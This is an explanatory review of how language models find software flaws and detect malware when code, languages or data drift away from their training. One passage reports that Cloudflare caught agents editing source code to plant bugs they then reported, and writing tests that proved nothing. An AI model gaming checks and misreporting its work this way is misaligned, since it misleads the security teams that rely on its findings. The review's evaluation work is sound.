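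GPT-6 Sol started with Ghidra, a free disassembler, and Microsoft's symbols, which are files that list the names of functions and other parts of a program. The researchers then removed these aids one at a time. The model reported 37% fewer distinct bugs without symbols and 67% fewer without the disassembler. Commercial disassemblers raised the count by about a fifth. The Windows code was the same every time, so the losses come from the missing aids. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the losses, though, because names also carry information about what the code is for, and a human analyst would find the work harder without them too. Device makers often ship software without symbols, so the result without them is probably the better guide to how the model would do on a router or an industrial controller.

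More searching didn't make up for a weaker model. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found an unknown defect, another model had inspected the same function by the same stage of its own run and never reported a bug there. The three models with downloadable weights found 13 to 19 bugs each, compared with 25 to 116 for the leading closed models.

Firmware, the software built into devices, seems harder still. Finite State (2026), a product-security company, reported analysing 35 firmware images with language models. Of 802 suspected injection flaws that survived a first round of checks, its team could demonstrate only 68, or 8%. OpenAI's agents reproduced 75% of their candidates in Linux, where they had the source code. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because firmware often needs an imitation of the original hardware to run at all. Some of the other 734 may be real flaws that the team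 couldn't trigger.

### Flaws of logic and design

Forescout's system was best at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with logic or design flaws, such as values that were supposed to be random but were predictable. For example, a TCP connection begins with a number that strangers should not be able to guess. If a device's network stack chooses guessable numbers, an attacker may be able to forge messages that the device accepts as part of the connection. The stack still connects normally, so the agents can't confirm the flaw by watching for a crash.

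Unfamiliarity explains only part of this weakness. Security researchers have written about weak randomness for decades, so the models have presumably learned a great deal about it. Xiong and Zhang's agent also missed most of the weak-encryption flaws in Java, even though Java is one of the most common languages. The difficulty seems to be that the code works as written, and the mistake lies in what the author chose. To notice it, a model has to work out what property the code should have and check whether the code has it.

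For weak randomness, that property is public knowledge. For many other logic flaws it exists only in a company's policies.

### Rules that exist inside one organisation

If one shop requires a second manager to approve any refund over $500, code that lets a single manager refund $900 is flawed there but correct in a shop without that rule. In the notation used earlier, x is the same and y differs. Even a model trained on every public program couldn't tell which shop's code it was examining, because the missing fact is about the company. Someone has to supply the rule when the model is used, or the model has to find it in the company's own material.

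The code often shows part of the rule. If forty functions check for a second approval before paying out and the forty-first doesn't, the exception looks suspicious even to a reader who has never heard of the policy. If no function makes the check, nothing in the code shows that it is missing. Some scanners already gather this kind of context. The one described in Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) starts with agents that study a codebase and document its architecture.

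Names also provide such clues. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes a tool for Python web applications that attaches a plain-language description, such as "file path from user", to each value. A language model updates the description as the value moves through the code, and the tool flags any value that reaches an operation where it doesn't belong. In one example, a program checks uploads with its own function, `allowed_file`. The static-analysis tool CodeQL doesn't recognise the function as a safeguard, but a model can guess its purpose from the name.

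On a set of known vulnerabilities and their patches, the tool reached 87% precision and 88% accuracy, and it did about equally well on flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff. It also found 15 potential new vulnerabilities in 103 open-source projects, nine of which developers have confirmed. The tool looks for common web flaws such as path traversal and SQL injection, so the results show that a model can understand unfamiliar safeguards against familiar attacks. That is easier than working out an application's own rules, such as who may approve a refund. Relying on names can also mislead the model, since a function called `allowed_file` may check less than its name suggests.

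Flaws in companies' own software make up a large part of what attackers can use, according to one vendor. Armadin, a start-up that tests its clients' systems by attacking them with AI, reported that 88% of the severe weaknesses it found would not have appeared in software vendors' advisories. Defects in software the clients had written themselves made up 67% of the critical findings in that group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories*. Armadin didn't disclose how many clients or findings the figures cover. The figures show that AI can find flaws in private software, but not how many it missed. A breach of an unwritten refund rule would be among the easiest to miss.

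Other evidence also suggests that models can handle private code when its rules are public. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a scanning system that found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver (a program that lets Windows control a device), with no false alarms. The driver had never been published, but the conventions for writing Windows drivers are public. The 20-point drop in F1 on Teamscale's private code is evidence to the contrary, though it comes from much older models working without tools.

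### Code that looks odd but behaves the same

Huang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, rewrote code without changing its behaviour to find out whether models were relying on how it looked. This also isolates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the flaw stays the same and only its appearance changes. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 149 papers on AI for code and concluded that simple rewrites of this kind often sharply reduce accuracy in detecting vulnerabilities.

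The strongest models are much less affected by renaming alone. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, which has more than 2,000 short Java programs, then repeated the test after renaming the variables, methods and classes.

| Model | F1, original names | F1, renamed | Precision, renamed | Recall, renamed |
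|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| A detector that flags everything | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last row is calculated from the benchmark's 51.6% share of vulnerable programs. After renaming, GPT-4o did hardly better than a detector that flags everything. Several weaker models started near that level, so their scores had little room to fall, and a small drop doesn't mean they understood the code. GPT-5 and o3-mini started above that level and kept nearly all of their lead. Lu and colleagues found a much larger drop of 27 points, but they made several changes at once and also required models to give the right explanation.

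Obfuscation goes further than renaming and rewrites a whole program so that it is hard to read but still works. Companies use it to protect their code, and malware authors use it to hide what theirs does. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind BenchVul, had GPT-4o rewrite 565 files with known flaws. The files were in C, C++, Python and Solidity, and each was rewritten in 12 ways, from removing comments to restructuring the whole program. Fifteen models, with between 7 and 671 billion weights where the size is public, then looked for the flaws. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw.

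Overall, the models found about as many flaws after rewriting as before, but not all the same ones. In 7.5% of Python comparisons, for example, they missed a flaw they had found before the rewrite, and in 6.7% they found one they had missed. The researchers suggest that some rewrites helped by removing misleading surface features. The models may also just have been inconsistent. Before any rewriting, they found on average only 15% to 19% of the flaws in C, C++ and Python, and a model that understands the code so poorly may change its answer whenever the text changes.

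The heaviest rewriting made models miss many more flaws. Virtualisation, which translates a program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them, hid up to about 80% of the flaws that models had found in C and C++ before the rewriting. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on C fell from 29% to 5%. Mixing a second programming language into the code had the next-largest effect, at around 75%. The true effects may be smaller, because GPT-4o did the rewriting and any flaw it accidentally removed would count as a miss.

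The researchers also tried counting any alarm as a success, even one that named the wrong flaw. Rewriting the code then rarely reduced the scores and often raised them. One Qwen model went from 39% to 80% on C code after renaming. They conclude that obfuscation does little harm to yes-or-no judgements. But every file in the test had a flaw, so a model that flags everything would score 100%. The unfamiliar names may have made the Qwen model more suspicious, and it might have flagged safe code just as often.

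The coding agents GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex generally found more of the flaws than the models did alone, but virtualised code still caused them trouble. The researchers tested them on only the ten files from each dataset that the models had reacted to most strongly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Rare programming languages

Li and colleagues found that obfuscation caused models the most trouble in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). In 10.7% of the Solidity comparisons, models missed a flaw after obfuscation that they had found before, compared with 7.5% to 9.2% for the other languages. Solidity has much less public code than Python, and the researchers suggest that scarce training data may be the cause.

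Their own figures suggest a different conclusion. Before the code was rewritten, the models found an average of 58% of the Solidity flaws, far more than in the other languages. Rewriting can only make a model lose flaws it had already found, and the models lost about 18% of those in Solidity, compared with between 44% and 58% in C, C++ and Python. Solidity was therefore both the easiest language and the least affected by rewriting. That doesn't prove that rarity is harmless, since the Solidity files averaged only 35 lines, compared with 172 to 256 for the others, and covered nine types of flaw.

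The results are much starker for languages that hardly anyone uses. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompt included the language's documentation. The table gives the best score any model achieved with any method.

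| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Neither examples nor tools closed the gap. Three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting the models run their programs, read the errors and try again up to five times produced the 11.2% score on Befunge-98, but the models still scored zero on Whitespace.

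Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to unfamiliarity but accept that the languages are hard by design. The table suggests that the design matters a lot, since more public code doesn't go with higher scores among the five esoteric languages. Befunge-98, for example, did better than Brainfuck with a small fraction of the projects. Sharma and Chopra also cite earlier work on Pyth, a very terse language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 17% to 31%. Models seem to learn new notation for familiar ideas from a few examples much more easily than a new way of computing.

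The results on Pyth are probably more relevant to security work, because older business languages such as COBOL and the languages of industrial controllers have variables, conditions and arithmetic much like those of common languages. VulnLLM-R's good results on Java, which was missing from its fine-tuning data, also suggest that knowledge of a flaw can carry over to another language. Writing a program is also a different task from finding a mistake in one, and five attempts are few compared with the hours an agent can now spend on a problem.

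### Where the evidence of harm is strongest

The evidence of trouble is strongest for heavily rewritten code. Fifteen models examined the same flaws before and after rewriting, and after the most thorough rewriting they missed most of the flaws they had originally found in C and C++. Renaming alone has little effect on the best models.

Compiled programs cause the next most trouble. The comparison with and without symbols is just as clean, but it covers only one model, and agents still found 146 previously unknown defects in Windows.

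Forescout's results and the Java tests agree on logic and design flaws, but neither separates the effect of unfamiliar code from the effect of having no crash to confirm a finding.

The evidence on rules inside one organisation is weaker, although the argument that public data can't teach them is the hardest to answer. Few measurements exist, partly because publishing a test set would reveal a company's private rules. This ranking therefore shouldn't be taken as a ranking of danger, especially since all companies have their own rules and few run virtualised code.

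Rare languages rank last as a source of trouble, even though models score worst on them. Those scores come from tests of writing programs in languages designed to be awkward, and the one test of finding flaws, on Solidity, gave the opposite result.

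## Does the same problem affect malware and intrusion detection?

Security teams also use machine learning to decide whether a file is malicious, and whether network traffic or a computer's activity log shows a break-in. Training data goes out of date in these tasks too.

Malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, whereas a programmer who leaves a use-after-free in a program isn't trying to hide it. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) attributes the rewriting to the profit motive. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that malware developers often upload early versions to public scanning services and keep changing them until no scanner flags them.

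A search for flaws can skip code that is hard to judge, but a malware scanner has to give a verdict on every file. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million files a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a test can overwhelm the people who check the alarms.

Malware detection also has no equivalent of the crash that proves a memory error. Barbero and colleagues point out that asking for a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. Analysts can run a file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does, but this can take five minutes or more, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. Researchers mostly take their labels from antivirus products, whose verdicts on a new file take about a year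 to settle. Users of a detector may therefore not learn for months which of its verdicts were wrong.

### Why the order of the samples matters

Malware researchers tend to use "concept drift" for every kind of distribution shift, because they can rarely tell how much of a detector's error each kind causes. In the worst case, a new malware family has the same measured features as harmless apps, so the detector can't tell them apart.

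For years, most published tests hid the effect of drift. Researchers usually shuffled all their samples, trained on nine tenths, tested on the rest and repeated this until every sample had been tested. Shuffling gave the detector training examples from the same months as the test malware, and probably a close relative of every test family, whereas a detector in real use has no examples of future malware.

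*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) established time-ordered testing, in which every training sample is older than every test sample. The study evaluated two well-known detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malware. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the sequence of system functions the app calls. The figures are F1 scores.

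| Training and test samples | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test samples older than training samples | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row shows a shortcut that researchers can easily create by accident when they collect malware from one source and harmless apps from another. If the harmless apps are newer, they use Android functions that didn't exist when the malware came out, so the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.

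The share of malware in the test set also affects the scores. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both the training and test sets, the time-ordered F1 scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. A detector that flags every app would score 0.95 on that test. Estimates of the real share on Android range from 6% to 19%.

### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

McNdroid extends the time-ordered test to twelve years. Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps and described each by its static features (such as permissions), its behaviour in a sandbox, and a graph of which functions call which. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 only. The table gives F1 scores for two of the detectors, one built from decision trees (LightGBM) and one from a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

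| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, static features | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| Decision trees, best combination of the three | 0.926 | 0.397 | 0.479 |
| Transformer, static features | 0.885 | 0.395 | 0.289 |

Most of the drop in scores had occurred by 2016–2017, and after that they varied widely from year to year. The transformer did no better than the decision trees on static features, so changing the type of model did not prevent the drop when the training data was the same.

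In one respect, F1 makes the decline look worse than it is. Kamol and colleagues also measured how often a detector gives a malicious app a higher score than a harmless one. For the decision trees on static features, this fell from 98% in 2014 to 82% in 2016–2017 and was 84% afterwards. Random scoring would give 50%. The detector still ranked apps fairly well, so part of the drop in F1 came from a badly placed cut-off score, which a team can move if it has some recent labelled samples.

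Attackers caused only some of the drift. Harmless apps moved further from their 2013 patterns than malware did, probably because Android itself and the tools for building apps changed. A detector would therefore become less accurate even if malware authors kept their methods the same.

Results with retraining are closer to practice, since nobody would run a 2013 detector unchanged in 2025. Kamol and colleagues tried two methods, the better of which chose 400 apps a month for labelling and retrained on them. With static features, its F1 was 0.870 in 2016–2017 and 0.705 in 2018–2025. The other method, CADE, fell to 0.206 with the same number of labels. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, also warns that retrained detectors may not stay consistent.

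Drift is faster in some datasets than in others. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) updated ten Android malware detectors every month on apps from 2021 to 2024, and F1 still trended downwards for all of them. When they repeated the test with some of the detectors on three older datasets, F1 declined mildly on one and not at all on the other two.

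### Do language models drift less?

Malware authors can change how a program looks more easily than what it has to do, such as hide itself, survive a restart and contact its owner. A model that recognises these actions should therefore stay accurate longer than one that counts bytes. Language models may have learned to recognise them from public code and security writing. But their training data may also describe the malware in the test, which would bring back the error that time-ordered testing was meant to remove.

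*Moirae* (2026) reports the widest gap between language models and a trained detector. Its language-model agents run Android apps and judge their behaviour without special training. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The agents' recall still dropped to about 77% in 2021, because some malicious apps did not behave maliciously when run. The comparison heavily favours the agents, because a language model available in 2026 could have learned from years of text about malware from the test period.

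Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, uses the language model for a narrower task. The system splits a Windows program into its functions and discards those that resemble standard libraries. A Qwen3 model then turns each remaining function into a list of 4,096 numbers, so functions that do similar things get similar lists. The system looks up the most similar functions in a database of labelled programs. It flags a function if more than 70% of the similarity-weighted matches are malicious, and the whole file if it flags more than 15% of the functions.

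The database holds files first seen before June 2022, and the test files appeared from June 2023 onwards. Karbab compared the system with two detectors trained on the same files. One applies decision trees to the EMBER features, such as byte counts and header fields. The other, ResNeXt+, treats the file as an image. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test files first seen | AsmRAG | EMBER | ResNeXt+ |
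|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2023 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| October 2023–January 2024 | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| February–May 2024 | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.913 |
| June–December 2024 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.898 |

Over about 18 months, AsmRAG lost 0.017 and EMBER lost 0.043. Another experiment supports the explanation that the language model ignores surface changes. Karbab compiled the source code of five malware families at different optimisation settings, which changes the machine instructions but not what the program does, and always tested on a setting missing from the training data. EMBER's F1 fell from 93.2% on unoptimised programs to 76.4% on the most heavily optimised ones, while AsmRAG's fell only from 96.8% to 94.0%.

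The Qwen3 models came out in 2025, after the newest test file, so the model may have trained on code or reports connected with the test malware. This probably matters less here than in Moirae, because the verdict comes from the labels in the older database and the model only measures similarity. The choice of files is a bigger limitation. All 17 malware families in the test also appear in the database, so the test covers only new versions of known families. Karbab also left out packed files, which malware writers compress or encrypt to hide the code.

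The family counts also raise doubt about the dates. Karbab describes a split based only on when each file first appeared, yet almost exactly 20% of every family is in the test set, from 334 of 1,671 Virlock files to 92 of 459 Muce files. A single cut-off date would be very unlikely to divide 17 families in the same proportion. If the split was partly random, the test files were less new to the system than the dates suggest, and the drift figures are less reliable.

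### Rules written by a language model

Trident is the better-documented test. Saul and colleagues first had Google's Gemini 3 Pro classify 1,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, from sandbox reports. It caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files, far too many for practical use. It flagged one legitimate program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings.

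So they used Gemini to write detection rules instead:

1. Gemini read the reports on 4,307 malicious files from the first month of the dataset and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour.
2. The researchers discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless files from the same month, along with rules that didn't work properly. This left 8,648.
3. They grouped rules describing the same behaviour. A file that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. Gemini decides the cases in between.
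4. Trident takes a majority vote of these rules, Gemini's own verdict and a conventional decision-tree classifier that uses static features.

The test covered the 12 months that followed, from October 2019 to September 2020.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with Gemini for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
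| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The averages don't show how performance changed over the year. The static classifier's F1 fell from about 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident began and ended at 0.975. In the final month, the static classifier missed 15% of malware from families it had trained on and 27% from new families, while the rules missed 3% and 17%, respectively. Trident did about as well as a classifier that received new expert labels every month, so the language model mainly saved the cost of labelling.

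Some of this stability comes from using behaviour reports, but Neurlux, a neural network trained on the same kind of reports, fell behind the rules in the last six months. Saul and colleagues suspect that Gemini's general knowledge kept it from adopting shortcuts. They cite a sandbox dataset in which the word "Spotify" appeared only in malicious samples. An ordinary classifier would treat the word as a warning sign, but Gemini has learned that Spotify is a music service.

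Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, more than four years after the last test file. To check for contamination, the researchers collected malicious files first seen in 2026, had Gemini write new rules from 4,307 of them and tested the rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, against 94.2% for the rules alone on the older data. This is good evidence that Gemini can write useful rules for malware it has never read about. It is weaker evidence that the rules resist drift, because the files used to write and test them came from the same few months. When Gemini wrote rules from 2019 malware, it may already have known which tricks became common in 2020. The researchers also couldn't obtain harmless files from 2026, so they couldn't measure false alarms on current software.

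### Networks and logs the model has never seen

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) tested how well attack detectors trained on one network work on another. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on records of network connections written out as text, and compared it with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that takes the same records as numbers. One set of records came from an Australian research centre and the other from a Canadian one. In every test, half the connections were attacks.

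| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Australian | Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Canadian | Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |

On the Canadian network both models caught 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 78% of the normal connections, compared with 27% for XGBoost. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.667, slightly more than RoBERTa's score. When trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, both models missed at least 96% of the attacks. Atif and Ali suggest, but haven't tested, that the Canadian attacks, mostly floods of traffic, led the models to equate attacks with high volume, while the Australian attacks were quieter.

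XGBoost's true lead is probably smaller than the second row shows. Its F1 on the Canadian network was 0.05 with 36 features, 0.03 with 32 and 0.81 with 29, while its score on the home network barely changed. Atif and Ali chose the 29 features because of that result, so they had already used the Canadian network to select XGBoost's inputs before the final comparison. They also trained RoBERTa only once. RoBERTa did hold up better than XGBoost when they altered attack traffic on the home network to look more like normal traffic.

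Large general-purpose models need no training on a particular network, but they still struggle in unfamiliar environments. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on activity logs from computers under simulated attack. Average precision was 0.893 on one collection from DARPA but 0.614 on a later, noisier one, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.008% to 0.128%. A model with high precision could still have very low recall. On one machine, GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms, but its overall score implies that it caught only about 6% of the malicious activity.

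Sun and colleagues hid the datasets' names and saw no sign that the models had memorised the answers, although the data is public. A larger problem is that they used the official attack reports to cut out the relevant stretch of each log, with an equal period before and after it. A team monitoring its own computers couldn't do this because it doesn't know when an attack began. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar logs from the effect of harder ones.

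*Generality Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a better result from pairing a language model with a small specialised model. The small model handles general log messages, and the language model handles those specific to the new system. Together they reached an F1 above 0.90 on systems for which they had no labelled examples. However, the logs came from public datasets, so the language model may have seen them in training. The task was also to find signs of malfunction, which is easier than spotting an intruder who is trying to look normal.

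### Passing unfamiliar items to a person

If drift is unavoidable, a detector can at least decline to judge items that look unlike its training data. Researchers call this classification with rejection. In Transcendent, the system that Barbero and colleagues built, the detector first makes its usual prediction, such as "harmless". The system then computes a score for how unlike the known harmless apps the new one is, for example its distance from their average, and compares this with the scores of the known apps themselves:

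credibility = known apps of that class that are at least as unusual ÷ all known apps of that class

Suppose the detector has 1,000 known harmless apps, and 300 of them are at least as unusual as the new one. The credibility is 0.30, and the system keeps its verdict. If only four are at least as unusual, the credibility is 0.004, and the system quarantines the app for an expert to review. Each class has its own credibility threshold.

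This works only if the detector's mistakes look unusual, and Herzog and colleagues found that they often don't. With CADE, which measures distance in a similar way, errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical. A malicious app that closely imitates harmless ones has high credibility, so the system lets it through.

They also simulated a team that can examine between 50 and 400 rejected apps a month, over 30 months. Setting apps aside lowered F1 on the rest for most detectors, which can happen when a detector rejects malware it would have caught and keeps its confident mistakes. All four versions of Transcendent and one other method improved at every workload. The detector with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking, so a team that chooses by F1 alone may get a detector that is poor at picking which apps people should check. None of the detectors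 was a large general-purpose language model.

A related approach is to look for drift in the whole stream of files. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, drew a boundary around typical samples and retrained their classifiers only when the proportion falling outside it changed. This was nearly as accurate as constant retraining and took far fewer rounds. Detecting drift this way requires no labels, but retraining does. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose checking both individual files and the stream, with one warning for an unusual file and another for a week in which the files as a whole look unusual, but they present only a design and a test plan, without results.

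The time experts have to examine apps limits all of these schemes. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, or about 68,000 a month. Experts who can examine 400 apps a month could cover fewer than 1% of these packages, even if they never examined a harmless app.

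## How can a security team use a model whose training data fits its systems poorly?

A security team can't change a general-purpose model's training data and usually can't find out what was in it, but the team can choose which jobs to give the model, what to tell it and how to check its answers. These choices often matter more than the model's benchmark score.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 80% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. On a benchmark where half the functions are flawed, 89% of its alarms are right. A company then runs it on 10,000 of its own functions, of which 100 are flawed. The detector flags 80 of those and 990 of the 9,900 sound functions, so only about 7.5% of its alarms are right. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but a smaller share of its alarms are right because sound functions now outnumber flawed ones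 by 99 to 1.

| Set-up | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Better detector with half the false-alarm rate | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Detector plus a second model that keeps 90% of real flaws and rejects 80% of false alarms | 72 | 198 | 27% |
| Detector plus a reproduction test that keeps 90% of real flaws and rejects 99% of false alarms | 72 | 10 | 88% |

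In a reproduction test, the model has to produce an input that makes the program misbehave, and ordinary software then runs the program on that input. At the rates assumed here, adding the test helps far more than halving the detector's false-alarm rate would, but it causes the team to miss eight real flaws.

Those rates vary with the software. Finite State could demonstrate only 8% of its suspected firmware flaws, perhaps partly because firmware is hard to run. If the test confirmed only 30% of the 80 real flaws that the detector found, 71% of the remaining alarms would still be right, but the team would lose the other 56 flaws. If instead only one function in 1,000 were flawed, as might happen in heavily reviewed code, 42% of the alarms left by the original test would be right.

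Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's example, a small site logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. A detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than one normal record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson also cites research on power station and factory operators, which suggests that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

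### Searching the same code a thousand times

Low accuracy does less harm in a search, where a team can run the model many times. If one run has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 1,000 independent runs have about a 63% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000), and 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success, and that one run's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. Both assumptions can be false for a poorly matched model. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over two equally common kinds of flaw. The model has a 0.2% chance per run of finding the first kind, and never finds the second because those flaws break a company rule that the model doesn't know. A thousand runs would then find about 43% of the flaws, and no number of runs would find more than half.

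The team must also be able to recognise the successful run. When o3 found a known Linux flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Heelan also counted 28 false reports. Given more code, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, and Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. Replying to a reader, Heelan argued that even 99% nonsense is tolerable if there is some way to verify the answers. Without one, a team that made 1,000 runs, each with a 28% chance of a false report, would have to find a single correct report among about 280 wrong ones.

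A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. Suppose a team thinks a component has a 50% chance of containing a certain flaw, and that 1,000 runs would find it 63% of the time if it were there. If the runs find nothing, the chance falls only to about 27%. If the model can't recognise the flaw, the chance stays at 50%. In the example of 10,000 functions, the unflagged functions still include 20 flaws, and an attacker may need only one. Aas (2026), writing for a project that promotes safer programming languages, points out that developers could in theory fix their last vulnerability but probably couldn't know that they had.

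Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, scans its own code with language models but makes no claim about what share of the bugs they miss. It has found that a single run finds only about half the bugs that several runs find, and mostly the simpler ones. Later runs were still finding new bugs when it published its account in June 2026.

### Checking a finding by running the code

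A reproduction test suits a poorly matched model because whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what the model learned, however unusual the code. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, argues that language models are currently most useful where an automatic check can filter out wrong answers. False claims then fail the test, and a missed flaw leaves the team no worse off than before, provided it keeps up its other checks. If a manager cancels a manual review because the scan found nothing, the company becomes less safe.

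A passing test can also be worthless. Cloudflare caught agents editing the source code to make their attacks work, then reporting the bugs they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved only that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now requires an agent to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses before it can report anything. The test has to run against the original code, and ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake. It reports that the biggest improvement in quality came from giving the agents an isolated place to compile and crash programs.

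Some software is hard to run in such an environment. Cloudflare's agents can ask for tools they lack, and they made 25,472 of these requests across 128 codebases. One asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm an attack. A team can use the requests to see which parts of its systems it can't yet test.

A crash test also misses flaws that cause no visible failure, such as a refund paid without the required second approval. A developer can write a test to check that a lone manager can't refund $900, but only after someone has told the developer or the model about the rule. Even a reproduced defect may not be a security vulnerability. For example, curl's maintainers classed most of the real defects in one AI report as ordinary bugs.

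### Giving the model local knowledge

A security team can give the model documents and related files that supply some of what its training data lacked. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned more than 130 of its products with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It found 75 real vulnerabilities in about a month, compared with its usual five to ten. The false-positive rate averaged about 30% and varied widely with the information the researchers gave the models.

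The 30% is almost certainly the share of findings that were wrong, which would mean the 75 real vulnerabilities came with about 32 false ones. If the models had instead flagged 30% of all sound functions, fewer than 3% of their alarms would have been right in code where 1% of functions were flawed.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the rate fell as the company "trained the model on the environment it was searching". "Trained" probably means the researchers gave the model information, since Lee Klarich, the company's product chief, describes building a harness, the software around a model, to feed it context and threat intelligence. The article doesn't give the rates before and after.

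Cloudflare reports that the share of findings its checking agent rejected fell from 40% to 11%, and it credits the better context from its agents' initial study of each codebase. But it doesn't describe a controlled comparison, and the share could also have fallen because the checking agent became more lenient.

OpenAI's security agent, Codex Security, similarly writes a threat model for each project, describing what the program does and what it trusts, and the team can correct it. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during the trial, and that noise fell by 84% in one case. It doesn't give the starting rates, so false positives could have fallen from 60% to 30% or from 4% to 2%.

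A model can learn an unwritten local convention from the rest of the codebase. Microsoft gives an example from the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The code copied a record containing a pointer to a block of memory, then freed the block once for each copy, which let a stranger on the network take over the machine. The mistake spanned six files, and the best evidence of it was another place in the same code where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly. Windows source code isn't public, so an agent could hardly have learned this convention in training, but it could compare the two places. This method fails if the code handles every such copy incorrectly.

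Companies also have to limit how much information they give a model. Cloudflare keeps each agent below a quarter of the text it can handle at once, because an agent that reaches its full capacity loses track of what it found earlier.

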